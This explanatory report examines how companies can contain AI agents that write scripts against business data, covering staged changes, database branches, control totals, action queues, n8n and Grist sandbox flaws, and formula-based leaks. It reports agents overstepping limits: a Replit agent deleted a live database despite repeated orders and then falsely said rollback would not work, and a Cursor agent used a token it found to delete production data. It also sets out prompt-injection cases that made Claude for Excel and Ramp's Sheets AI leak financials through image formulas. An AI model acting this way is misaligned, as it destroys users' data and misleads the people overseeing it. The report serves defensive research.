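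Any mistakes in the scripts should be ones that agents really made, because planted errors can make both people and software look better at catching mistakes than they are. Researchers could add some prompt injections, but most scripts should be correct, as they would be in ordinary work. The trial should last several weeks, since reviewers who are alert on the first day may be approving everything by the thirtieth. It should use copies of workbooks that the participants know well, to test fairly whether their knowledge of the business helps.

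The main measure should be the number of harmful changes that get past reviewers, with separate counts for business errors and for security problems such as unexpected network calls. Researchers should also record how many correct scripts reviewers reject and how long reviews take. The trial would have to be large, because Hossain and colleagues had 20 people in each group, and halving the uncertainty in their comparison would take about four times as many.

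If reviewers still caught a good share of the remaining business errors after several weeks, the company would have a reason to pay for their time. If they caught almost none, it should reserve human review for a few high-stakes scripts and spend the money on better checks and ways to undo mistakes.

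## The case for keeping scripts off live data

A company can't catch every bad script, so advocates of keeping scripts off live data would prevent lasting harm by running each generated script on a copy. They would treat the result as a *staged change*, a proposed edit that stays apart from live data until the company has checked and accepted it. If the script overwrites the wrong column, or a prompt injection makes it delete half the regions, the company loses some time but can discard the copy and try again with its records intact.

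For the analyst's merge, the full cycle has six steps:

1. Take a snapshot. The system records the forecast exactly as it stands at 10:00 and makes a copy.
2. Run the script on the copy, with no access to the original.
3. Compute the difference. Software, not the agent, lists every cell that changed, with its old and new value.
4. Test the difference against rules that the agent can't edit.
5. Apply the difference as one transaction, which means that either every change reaches the live forecast or none does.
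6. Keep a way back, so that the finance team can restore the old version if someone finds a mistake next week.

A transaction prevents half-finished updates. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job that rebuilds three tables, each from the one before. The job replaces the first table and then crashes. Each table is still valid on its own, but a dashboard that combines them now mixes new figures with old ones, and its readers get no warning. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent's whole task. The work takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions and keeps certain required facts true. Otherwise the system reverses the work or compensates for its effects.

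Spreadsheet agents usually edit the live file. Copilot edits the shared workbook itself, and Microsoft warns that everyone with access can see its saved changes. OpenAI advises duplicating important files first, which gives the analyst a backup, but the agent still edits the original. She would be safer giving the agent the duplicate and copying the new column into the original after checking it.

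### Branches, replicas, masked data and version history

Copying a whole database for every script would be slow and expensive, so some databases offer branches. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that can change independently of its parent but shares as much unchanged data with it as possible. When a script edits a branch, the database stores only the parts that differ. Neon, a database host, also keeps a history of changes, typically for up to seven days, and can start a branch from any moment in it.

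*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, because they try out many alternatives. In *BranchBench*, no product could handle all the test workloads at scale. Neon read and wrote data at nearly full speed but took 25 times as long as its rival Dolt to create a branch. Dolt created branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and edits piled up. These limits are a problem for an agent that explores thousands of plans overnight, but the analyst needs only one or two branches.

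A branch protects the original from edits, but a script that can read the branch can read whatever the original contained.

A read-only replica is a copy that the system keeps up to date and that accepts no edits, so it suits questions and reports. A script can't damage the records through a replica, but it can still read them, and the newest entries may take a moment to appear. A replica also can't store the merge's results.

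Masked data consists of real records with the sensitive parts replaced, such as customer names swapped for codes. Synthetic data consists of invented records with a similar layout. Both reduce what a leak would expose, but a script that works on them may fail on the real forecast. Masking can remove the oddities that break a script, such as a stray space in a region name, and synthetic data contains only the oddities its maker thought of. Masking can also hide too little, since anyone who knows the company could probably identify its largest region from the revenue alone. The script also has to run on real figures eventually, because the totals posted to the ledger must be real.

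Version history keeps earlier versions of the live file, and Microsoft points Copilot users to it to reverse changes, but it only helps after the damage is done. If an analyst restores yesterday's workbook, she may also lose what her colleagues have entered since, and restoring it won't undo a decision that somebody has already based on a wrong figure.

### Row limits, key columns and control totals

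Suppose the analyst has merged the benchmark rates and now asks the agent to use them to divide next quarter's revenue among the regions again. The board has approved the company total of $84.0 million but left the regional split to the finance team. The quarter has 405 rows, one for each combination of 45 regions, three months and three products. The company sets three rules:

- The script may change at most 500 rows.
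- It must not change the key columns (region, month and product), which identify each row.
- The revenue column must still add up to $84.0 million. A sum that should be the same before and after a job is called a *control total*, and accountants use it to detect lost, duplicated or altered entries.

The benchmark file covers 42 of the regions, which bring in $80.0 million of the total. A correct script increases each of their rows by the region's benchmark growth rate, which raises their sum to $83.2 million. It then multiplies these rows by 80.0/83.2 so they add up to $80.0 million again. Asia starts at $12.0 million and has a benchmark rate of 7%, so its final value is 12.0 × 1.07 × 80.0/83.2, or about $12.35 million.

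The table compares this change with two faulty ones. In the first, the script leaves out the final multiplication. In the second, it uses a 4% growth rate for Asia, because the benchmark's "Asia" includes slow-growing Japan and the company's does not.

| | Correct change | Final step missing | Wrong rate for Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows changed (at most 500) | 378 | 378 | 378 |
| Key cells changed (none allowed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
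| Company total (must be $84.0 million) | $84.0 million | $87.2 million | $84.0 million |
| Asia's revenue (no rule) | $12.35 million | $12.84 million | $12.05 million |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

The control total catches the missing step. The wrong rate shifts about $0.3 million from Asia to other regions, but the control total can't catch this because the final multiplication makes the total come out right whatever rates the script uses. A control total reveals money that appears or vanishes but not money that moves between rows, and a prompt injection could exploit that.

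A limit on how much any region's figure can change would not help here. The correct change raises Asia's figure by 2.9% and the wrong one by only 0.4%, so a tight limit might reject the correct change and accept the wrong one. To catch the error, the company would need a rule that records what it counts as "Asia", or a reviewer who remembers that definition.

Requiring the total to match exactly would reject good work, because rounding 378 figures to the nearest dollar can shift the total by up to $189. The row limit would stop a script that mistakenly changed all four quarters, which would affect 1,512 rows. But an agent could make the same change in four smaller batches, so the company should count rows across the whole task.

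### When the agent can reach the original

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building apps with AI, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. At the time, Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app. According to SaaStr, the team had never imagined this. When some queries returned no results, the agent responded by running destructive commands, although it had been told repeatedly to leave things alone, including eleven times in capital letters.

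The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reported. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, though Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. A company should therefore test its recovery procedure in advance instead of asking the agent whether recovery is possible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development from production, the version that customers use. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the resulting feature, which gave each new app its own development database. Replit now does not let its agent modify the production database. In most apps the agent can view live data, but only through a read-only replica.

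When a user publishes a Replit app, changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, still reach production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of production with the changes applied, and waits for approval. But if the user renames a column and does not confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the column's data. Its rollback feature also does not restore databases by default, and users have to restore production separately.

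A more serious case followed on 24 April 2026. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a test version of the system. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the backups were also lost and the outage lasted 30 hours.

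The database's host, Railway, recovered the data. Abdelwahab describes the incident from the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token on the user's machine that covered the entire account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted immediately and made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and the backups.

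An agent can also mistake a live database for a disposable one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent gave that database to a tool that needs a disposable one, because the tool empties the database before starting work. The tool reset all 22 tables. Backups and other sources held most of the information, but the developer had to rebuild the site.

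In all these cases, the agent could access the live data. A test copy protects the records only if the agent has no credentials for the original, and a backup is much safer if the agent can't delete it.

### Data branches designed for agents

Bauplan Labs has built a data platform around keeping scripts off live data. The platform is a lakehouse, which stores a company's tables as files in cloud storage, where many programs can analyse them. Whenever an agent or a person runs a job, Bauplan creates a temporary branch of the data and writes the results there. If the job and its tests succeed, Bauplan merges all the new tables into the main branch together. If anything fails, the main branch stays as it was, and engineers can inspect the abandoned branch to find out why.

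*Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) describes running the code in containers without internet access. An engineer also writes a verifier, a small program that examines a branch and returns yes or no. After the verifier runs, a person gives the final approval. The three rules for the analyst's forecast could serve as a verifier.

Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, tested the design on a job that had crashed because two software packages were incompatible. Agents read the logs, created branches from production data and tried repairs. Some models succeeded and others, such as GPT-5-mini, failed, but none of the failures disrupted the lakehouse. The demonstration covered one kind of fault, and the people who ran it sell the product. It shows that the design can work, but not how often a verifier would let a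 bad repair through.

Sheng and colleagues, half of them from Bauplan, built a formal model of the design, used software to search it for bad outcomes, and found one. A job fails partway and leaves its branch open. An agent then starts new work from that branch, finishes successfully and merges the result, which brings the failed job's incomplete tables into production. Hiding failed branches would prevent this, but it would also stop engineers from reusing the parts that worked. A company with a simpler system could delete failed branches or bar agents from building on them.

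### Copies go stale

The most practical objection to working on a copy is that the live data keeps changing while the script runs. Suppose the agent copies the forecast at 10:00, and at 10:20 a colleague corrects Asia's revenue from $12.0 million to $11.4 million. If the system applies the agent's change at 10:30, it will overwrite the correction. Updating the copy regularly reduces the problem, but Sheng and colleagues point out that regular updates are expensive to maintain and that the copy still goes out of date between them.

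The usual safeguard is to compare the live data with the snapshot at commit, when the change is about to become permanent, and reject the change if anything relevant is different. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to what an agent has read as well as what it is about to write. That matters for the forecast because a colleague might correct a growth rate that the script used but did not change, and a system that compared only the edited cells would miss the correction.

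The system can then rerun the script on fresh data, or move the branch onto the latest version and keep the work already done. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database for agents, offers the second option, called rebasing. Either way, the system has to check the rules again, because a change that passed at 10:00 may break the control total at 10:30. In a very busy workbook the agent might have to start over several times, so a company may prefer to lock the relevant cells briefly or run large jobs at night.

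### Copies still contain secrets

A script that can make outbound requests can leak a copy of the forecast as easily as the original. Branching also creates more copies to protect, and people may forget to delete them.

Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) accept this objection in *Agentic Data Environments*. They argue that branches protect the state of the data but that a company also needs rules on where information may go, such as one that lets an agent put totals in a report but not individual receipts. They built such rules into five database engines and measured almost no slowdown on a standard set of queries. Asking an AI model to enforce the rules worked much worse. When they gave frontier models a simple rule and asked which of 13 queries broke it, the models scored 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

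Even firm rules can miss a leak that takes several steps. An agent could ask for a department's total travel costs, then ask for the same total without one employee. The rules allow both totals, but subtracting one from the other reveals that employee's expenses. Ang and colleagues say that catching this would require tracking information across databases, scripts and files, which they describe as future work. For now, a company gets more protection by leaving unneeded columns out of the copy and running the script without a network connection.

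### Emails and payments can't be undone

Even a company that can restore a table can't take back an email that a customer has read. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, notes that payments and messages often can't truly be undone because they change something the agent does not own. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

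Defenders of staging reply that the system should hold outside actions in a queue. *Cordon* (2026) allows a commit only when the whole task has passed its checks, every outside action is still in the queue, and the system can restore the local data. If the checks fail, the system discards the queue, so none of the actions reach anyone outside the company.

*Atomix* sorts actions by whether the system can reverse or delay them. An agent can reserve a hotel room immediately, because the system can cancel the reservation, perhaps for a fee. When the agent tries to send an email, the system queues the message, tells the agent it is queued, and sends it only after the commit. In a test with 500 emails that should have gone out and 500 that should not, the system sent all of the first group and none of the second.

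Mohammadi and colleagues also made tool calls fail at random in simulated customer service tasks. With a 30% chance of a fault in each call, agents using *Atomix* completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for a simpler method that returns to a saved point and replays the work. Most other methods completed two at most. *Atomix* therefore had no clear advantage over the simpler method in recovering from faults. The case for it depends more on the queue, because returning to a saved point can't recall an email that has already been sent.

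A queue doesn't suit every task. If the agent needs the bank's confirmation number before it can continue, a reply that the payment is waiting won't help, so the company has to split the job in two. When the system releases several queued actions, one may also fail after others have gone out.

The monthly ledger job fits a queue well because its only outside action comes last. The job can calculate the total on a copy, check it, and queue the entry. Just before posting, the system compares the total with the live forecast again. It also gives the entry a unique label so that the ledger can refuse a duplicate if the job restarts. If the entry is still wrong, an accountant can reverse it with a second entry, but reports issued in the meantime will contain the error.

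This works only if the script cannot bypass the queue. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that every action passes through their software and that somebody has classified it correctly. If a script can contact the mail server directly, or a developer has labelled "send invoice" as reversible, the message goes out before anyone has checked it.

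## Whether a sandbox inside the application can hold

A script that breaks out of its sandbox can get around a queue or any other control in the host application. Many business tools build that sandbox inside their own process, the running program that also holds their data and login details. They let people write scripts in an ordinary programming language, but before a script runs, the application blocks or rewrites any code that could reach beyond the script's own data, such as a command that opens a file. Running the script in the same process is fast because the application doesn't have to start a second program and pass data to it. There is also nothing extra to install.

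Critics of language filtering doubt that it can ever be reliable for a general language such as JavaScript or Python. These languages offer many ways to refer to the same thing. A script can assemble a name from fragments while it runs, or follow links from a harmless value to a powerful one. An attacker needs only one unblocked route, so the filter's developers have to anticipate all of them, including those that new language features add. The objection is weaker for a small expression language, which offers far fewer routes.

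### How n8n runs code

n8n, a workflow tool that companies can run on their own servers, has a long public record of sandbox flaws, which makes it a useful test. It runs two kinds of user-written code. Expressions, as n8n describes them, are small pieces of JavaScript-like code inside a step's settings. In the analyst's monthly job, an expression might put the forecast's total into the amount field of the ledger entry. The Code node is a workflow step that holds a longer script in JavaScript or Python. An agent could write either kind, and its code can outlast the feature that produced it. According to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*, the next major version removes an older AI tool for writing Code node scripts, but the scripts it generated keep running.

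n8n's server evaluates expressions when a workflow runs. Its original engine rewrites each expression so that the names in it point to workflow data instead of the server's own functions, then runs it in the main n8n process. n8n's *Expression engine* now calls this the "legacy" engine, warns that it runs expressions without isolation, and announces plans to remove it. Since version 2.35.0, released in the summer of 2026, the server has used a V8 isolate by default. V8 is a widely used JavaScript engine, and an isolate is a separate instance of it with its own memory. The isolate is still inside the n8n process, but its code shouldn't be able to touch anything outside unless n8n passes it in.

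Code node scripts go to a task runner, a separate program that executes them and sends back the results. n8n's *Set up task runners* describes two modes:

- In internal mode, n8n starts the runner on the same machine and under the same user account as itself. A script that escapes the runner's sandbox has the same access as n8n, including to stored login details. n8n calls this mode "insecure by design" and advises against it in production, although it is still n8n's default setting.
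- In external mode, the runner works in its own container beside n8n, so an escaped script should end up in that side container.

Before version 2.0, companies could also leave the runners off, in which case Code node scripts ran in the main process. Vulners' *Self-hosted n8n has Legacy Code node that enables arbitrary file read/write* describes a flaw in that setup that let anyone who could edit workflows read and write files on the server.

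### The record of sandbox flaws

The table below lists flaws in n8n's sandboxes that became public between December 2025 and September 2026, compiled from security companies' notices and public vulnerability databases. The entries for December and January come from Rapid7's *N8n Expression Rce* (2025), AhnLab's *N8n Security Update Advisory*, GCVE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1470* (2026).

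The February entries come from GitLab's *n8n Has Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE* (2026), Corgea's notice of the same name, Lutra Security's *n8n* (2026), NVD's *CVE-2026-27495* and another record in GCVE. The later entries come from NVD's *CVE-2026-65591*, Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72765*, GitLab's *n8n* (2026), Corgea's *n8n*, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-85169* and the September records in GCVE.

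| Made public | Component | Who could use the flaw | Effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Expressions | A logged-in user | Run code with n8n's privileges | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| January 2026 | Python runner | Someone able to run Python in a workflow | Escape the runner's sandbox | 2.3.5, 2.4.2 and releases after 1.123.14 |
| 27 January 2026 | Expressions | A logged-in user | Run code with n8n's privileges | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |
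| 4 February 2026 | Expressions | A workflow editor | Run commands on the server | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 |
| Early February 2026 | Python in the Code node | A logged-in user | Run code outside the sandbox | 2.4.8 |
| 25 February 2026 | Expressions | A workflow editor | Run commands on the server | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| February 2026 | JavaScript runner | A workflow editor | Internal mode: take over the server. External mode: reach other tasks on the runner | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
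| July 2026 | Expressions (legacy engine) | A workflow editor | Run code with n8n's privileges | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 |
| 22 July 2026 | Expressions | A workflow editor | Run commands on the server | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |
| 22 July 2026 | Expressions (V8 isolate) | A workflow editor | Disrupt n8n for everyone | 1.123.67, 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |
| By early September 2026 | Expressions (a helper for values an AI supplies) | A workflow editor | Run code in the main n8n process | 1.123.73, 2.35.4, 2.36.2 |
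| 8 September 2026 | Expressions (legacy engine) | A logged-in user | Run code on the server | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |
| 8 September 2026 | Expressions (server and editor) | A logged-in user | Run code on the server and in other users' browsers | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |

Ten of the 13 flaws were in expressions, and nine of those ten let someone run code on the server, a rate of about one a month. The list omits another critical escape from the Python code step, which n8n included in a security bulletin, and a further flaw in the Python runner, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *n8n security advisory (AV26-379)* (2026) listed in April.

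Several of these flaws reopened what an earlier fix had closed. Cybersecurity Help's *Remote code execution in n8n expression evaluation* (2026) attributes the flaw of 4 February to an incomplete fix in December. Lutra Security describes the flaw of 25 February as a further result of the December problem. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Security Joes then looked for a way around the February fix and found one in July. It relied on two gaps that n8n's tests didn't cover.

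This suggests that the patches closed individual routes but left the underlying weakness in place. The legacy engine runs untrusted code alongside everything it is supposed to protect, so a gap in the filter can expose the whole server. Researchers probably found some of these flaws because earlier published ones encouraged them to look, but the flaws were still real.

The V8 isolate has a better record so far. The flaw disclosed in it in July let an attacker disrupt n8n but not run commands, and one of the September flaws affected only the legacy engine. But the evidence is still limited, because the flaw in the helper for AI-supplied values affected some versions that used the isolate by default, and CERT.hr does not specify which engine was vulnerable.

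n8n has also added an option, off by default, that evaluates simple expressions directly. It covers a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values. This resembles the small expression language that critics would prefer, but n8n still sends every other expression to the full engine. The option would only restrict an attacker if n8n refused those other expressions.

### What an external runner protects

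In internal mode, the February flaw in the JavaScript runner could let an attacker take over the whole n8n server. In external mode, the attacker might see or interfere with other tasks on the same runner but could reach little else, because n8n's database, encryption key and stored logins are outside the side container. GitLab's *n8n has In-Process Memory Disclosure in its Task Runner* (2026) describes another flaw, which exposed leftover data in memory, possibly including passwords from earlier tasks. Using an external runner similarly limited that leak to the runner's own memory.

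Another team's script on the same runner might still read the forecast. An external runner also doesn't isolate expressions, because n8n's server evaluates them. A company that moved its Code nodes to external runners in January would still have been exposed to the expression flaws that followed.

Putting code in a separate process doesn't necessarily make it slower. n8n's *Task Runners for Code node* reports that moving JavaScript out of the main process raised the company's benchmark from about 6 to 35 workflow runs per second. The comparison is with n8n's older method, so it doesn't show that separation is faster in general.

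Reliability may be a bigger drawback. *PSA*, a user's post on n8n's community forum, reports that external runners kept crashing at start-up after an update in February 2026, which made every Code node fail. In *External task runners*, another user found that n8n still ran scripts on an internal runner even though they had selected external mode, so a company should check where its scripts actually run. Installation should become less of an obstacle, since n8n 3.0, now in early access, requires companies that host it themselves to use containers anyway.

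### Grist and the limits of WebAssembly

Grist is a spreadsheet program that uses Python for its formulas. Because people may open spreadsheets they don't trust, it offers several sandboxes to run the formulas in. One ran Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, on Node, a program that executes JavaScript on servers. In January 2026, Grist's maintainers disclosed that this option was unsafe. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026), states that "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox barrier". If a Grist server used that option and someone opened a malicious document, the document could run any program on the server.

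WebAssembly restricts which memory a script can access, but the surrounding program can still supply powerful functions. Pyodide, which runs Python in WebAssembly, comes with a bridge that lets Python use JavaScript. In a browser, JavaScript can do only what a web page can do, because the browser is itself a sandbox. On Node, JavaScript can normally open files and start other programs, so the same Pyodide code is much more dangerous on a server than in a browser.

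Grist fixed the problem in version 1.7.9 by running Pyodide under Deno, a JavaScript runtime that denies access to files, the network and other programs unless whoever starts it grants permission. Python code can still reach the JavaScript runtime, but it can do far less there as long as Grist grants few permissions. For companies that couldn't update right away, the maintainers recommended switching to Grist's gVisor sandbox.

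The same weakness appeared in a tool for running Python code from AI models. GitLab's *MCP Run Python has a Sandbox Escape & Server Takeover Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the tool, which also used Pyodide, did not isolate Python from the JavaScript program around it. Any code that a user or model supplied could reach that program and potentially take over the server.

Figma's plugin sandbox also uses WebAssembly, but it keeps objects inside the sandbox separate from those outside. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that scripts run in WebAssembly. It is more useful to know which functions the surrounding program exposes and what those functions can do. n8n stopped using Pyodide for its Code node in version 2.0. Python scripts in that node now need an external runner, according to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*.

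### The case for keeping the sandbox inside

Defenders of in-application sandboxes reply that the n8n flaws were less serious in practice than they sound. Most of them required an account with permission to create or edit workflows. Companies give that permission to people they trust, few of whom are likely to attack the server. n8n also patched flaws quickly. Security Joes found one on 14 July and reported it the next day, and n8n released a fix on 22 July. When Security Joes wrote its report, it had seen no attacks using the flaw.

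Stronger isolation can also bring risks. Activepieces, a rival workflow tool, uses V8 isolates in its own cloud service and recommends them to large customers. It can also isolate each run in a fresh process, but this generally requires a container with special privileges on the host machine. A malicious workflow that escaped could then reach the kernel. For some companies, an isolate in an ordinary container may be safer than process isolation in a privileged one.

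The argument about accounts has exceptions. n8n's bulletin lists a flaw in n8n's web forms that let people without an account make n8n evaluate expressions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) warns that attackers may combine a flaw that needs an account with one that doesn't. Cloud Acropolis, a hosting vendor with an interest in the subject, notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the December flaw among those that attackers have exploited, so the account requirement evidently did not stop everyone.

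### When an agent edits the workflow

In their reply, the defenders assume that the account holder decides what goes into a workflow. An agent that builds workflows uses an account with editing rights, but text from outside the company can influence what it writes. Suppose the analyst asks an agent to extend her monthly job so that it imports new benchmark files. One file contains a prompt injection, which the agent follows by adding a malicious expression to the job. In n8n, the edit looks like an ordinary one by an authorised user, even though the attacker never had an account.

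Even without a sandbox escape, an agent that follows injected instructions could misuse any service that the analyst's job connects to. An escape could extend the damage to the rest of the company, because n8n stores login details for many services. According to The Hacker News, an attacker who used the July flaw could obtain the key that decrypts them. An injection into the analyst's agent might therefore expose the payroll system or the customer database, even if she has no access to either.

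Until a company installs a fix, the usual advice is to let only fully trusted users edit workflows. Agents also undermine this advice, because an agent that reads strangers' files can't be fully trusted, however trustworthy its user is. If such an agent can edit workflows, a week without a patch exposes the company to anyone who can get text in front of the agent, not just to a few insiders or stolen accounts.

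None of the n8n records in the table describes an agent escaping this way, and a model might refuse to write obviously hostile code. But GCVE documents a flaw in n8n's own AI assistant that involved part of the same chain. When the assistant helped a user connect a service, text it had fetched from outside could influence where n8n sent a test request, which could carry the user's credentials. The attack needed the user to bring the text into the set-up process and didn't involve a sandbox escape.

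Other controls in the same application may not make up for a weak sandbox. n8n lets a company restrict which workflows may call a given workflow, but until September 2026 it failed to enforce that restriction when someone gave the workflow to an agent as a tool. Because of another flaw, an anonymous person who had submitted a form could release a workflow that was waiting for approval.

One of the September flaws let an expression run code in another user's browser when the editor previewed it, so opening an agent's workflow to review it could have exposed a colleague to attack. n8n fixed that flaw and strongly recommends a sandboxed engine for the editor, but the editor still uses the legacy engine by default.

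### What evidence would settle the matter

Counts of published flaws can't settle the disagreement by themselves, because they also depend on how many people use a product, how hard researchers look, and whether a vendor reports related problems together or separately. A low count might mean that a sandbox is strong or that nobody has tested it.

A better comparison would cover many workflow and spreadsheet tools and group their flaws by sandbox design, such as language filters, V8 isolates, WebAssembly and separate containers. For each design, researchers would estimate flaws per year of use, the share that reached the host machine, and the share that reopened a hole that had been fixed. They should include flaws in the functions that connect a sandbox to its host, since those caused the trouble in Grist. n8n allows an unusually fair comparison because its two server engines run the same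 expressions in the same product, though researchers have had much longer to study the legacy engine.

Independent testers could correct for that by spending equal time attacking each design. They would need the same access to each design's source code, and each sandbox would have to offer the same useful functions, because a sandbox that lets scripts do almost nothing is easy to secure. They should also publish unsuccessful attempts, so that readers can tell whether a design resisted attack or was never attacked.

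The testers should also study agents, for example by giving one ordinary workflow tasks along with outside files, some containing prompt injections, and running the resulting workflows on disposable servers. They should report how often hostile code gets into a workflow separately from how often it escapes the sandbox. A model that rarely writes such code would lower the first rate without making the sandbox stronger.

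If isolates resisted escape about as well as containers over several years, with agents writing much of the code, many companies could reasonably avoid the extra work of running a separate container. If new escapes kept appearing at a rate close to that of n8n's expression flaws, agent-written code should run outside the application, even with some loss of speed and reliability.

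## Whether data can leak through what a script writes back

Even a script that runs outside the application, in a sandbox that never fails, has to return its results. In a spreadsheet, those results can include formulas, which Excel or Google Sheets continues to evaluate after the sandbox has shut down.

Even a hostile script can't send data anywhere while it runs without a network connection, but what it writes back can still leak data. A formula in a live sheet runs inside the host application, which normally does have a network connection, and it may run again whenever somebody opens the workbook. If an agent puts confidential figures into a formula that contacts an outside server, the application will send them to that server.

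Python in Excel satisfies both sides of the dispute, because its container has no network connection and can return only values or images. The dispute is mainly about agents that edit a workbook directly, which have no such limit on their output.

### Functions that contact a server

Most spreadsheet functions only calculate, but a few fetch something from the web. The server receives the full address of each request, and an address can contain data, so fetching something can also leak information. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a secure command line for agents, therefore treats every outbound request as a possible leak. The examples below come mostly from lists by PromptArmor and Anthropic.

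| What the function does | Examples | When it contacts a server |
|---|---|---|
| Loads a picture from an address | IMAGE | When the application calculates the cell |
| Fetches text or tables | WEBSERVICE in Excel; IMPORTDATA, IMPORTXML, IMPORTHTML and IMPORTFEED in Google Sheets | When the application calculates or refreshes the cell |
| Uses an online service | STOCKHISTORY and TRANSLATE in Excel | When the application calculates the cell |
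| Reads from a connected data source | The CUBE functions and RTD in Excel | When the connection refreshes, if the source is on another machine |
| Creates a link | HYPERLINK | When a person clicks it |

The risk of a leak is greatest with functions such as IMAGE and WEBSERVICE, which let the formula's author choose the server to contact. TRANSLATE sends text to Microsoft's own service, which may break a company's rules but does little to help an attacker steal data. Anthropic's list of functions that trigger a confirmation pop-up in Claude for Excel omits HYPERLINK, although a link can also send data out when someone clicks it.

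Plain values such as numbers, dates and text are safer because they do nothing by themselves. A picture is also fairly safe if the script returns the picture itself. Returning only an address is less safe because the application then has to contact a server to load the picture. Returned code is the riskiest because it can later do anything the person who runs it has permission to do.

The values a script writes can still be unsafe. Spreadsheets often treat text that starts with an equals sign as a formula, so the application has to store it as text. Text can also contain a prompt injection for the next agent that reads the sheet. And a workbook may already have a formula that sends a cell's contents to an outside service, such as a currency converter. If a script writes a confidential number into that cell, the formula will send it out. A checker therefore has to look at both what the script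 writes to a cell and which formulas depend on that cell.

### Claude for Excel, Ramp and Copilot

PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes a leak through Claude for Excel that the firm documented on 18 November 2025, during a private test release. A user with a confidential financial model copied industry growth figures from an outside source into another sheet. The figures came with hidden text. When the user asked for a visualisation comparing the model with the figures, the hidden text misled Claude into proposing a formula that would load an image from an attacker's server.

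Claude for Excel first asked for permission to "set a cell range", under the heading "Add visualization", but did not show the formula. Once the user agreed, Excel tried to load the image, and that request sent the attacker a summary of the company's revenue projections and margins.

Excel can warn people before a workbook contacts an outside service, but no warning appeared. PromptArmor lists at least five situations in which Excel shows no warning, including when the user created the workbook on their own computer or marked it as trusted. Most confidential forecasts probably fall into one of those two groups. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the image had loaded, treated it as an error and replaced it with an ordinary chart, which hid the evidence that the data had already been sent.

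Anthropic added a warning before PromptArmor tested the public version on 24 November. The red warning is meant to appear when a formula could contact a server, and it shows the formula. In the test, it did not always appear, and it could omit part of what the formula would send. PromptArmor suspected that a language model decided when to show it. A parser that looks for function names would be more reliable. Anthropic also made Claude Opus 4.5 the default model. It resisted the injection much better, but users could select Sonnet 4.5, on which the attack still worked.

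Ramp, a financial software company, offers a web spreadsheet with an agent called Sheets AI. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* reports nearly the same leak there, except that the agent could insert formulas without anyone's approval. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, explaining that the report had arrived during a change to its disclosure programme, and said on 16 March that it had fixed the problem. The published timeline does not describe what Ramp changed.

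These two cases support the critics of isolation, because neither attack required the agent's code to escape a sandbox or connect to the network. In the ChatGPT for Google Sheets case, by contrast, PromptArmor found that a script sent the workbooks out while it was running, so limiting that script's network connections might have helped.

The third case, an Excel flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-26144, is less clear. Microsoft (2026) rated it critical and released a fix on 10 March. Excel failed to neutralise some input when it generated web content, which is known as cross-site scripting. An attacker might be able to use the flaw to make Copilot's Agent Mode "exfiltrate data via unintended network egress" without the user clicking anything. Microsoft knew of no attacks and considered them unlikely.

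Assessments of the flaw's severity differ. Microsoft (2026) rates it 7.5 out of 10 in the public record and lists no user interaction, while NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, rates it 4.7 and lists interaction as required. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that the preview pane could trigger it, but Microsoft's advisory rules that out.

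Microsoft does not describe an agent writing a formula into a cell, so this flaw is weak evidence about leaks through write-back. The flaw does show that an application's network access can expose data even when the generated script has no network access. Installing the update stopped it, but limiting what scripts return might not have.

### Values only, or no external content

The simplest remedy is to let a script return only values. This would have stopped the leaks in Claude for Excel and Ramp's Sheets AI, regardless of the model's judgment or the user's approval.

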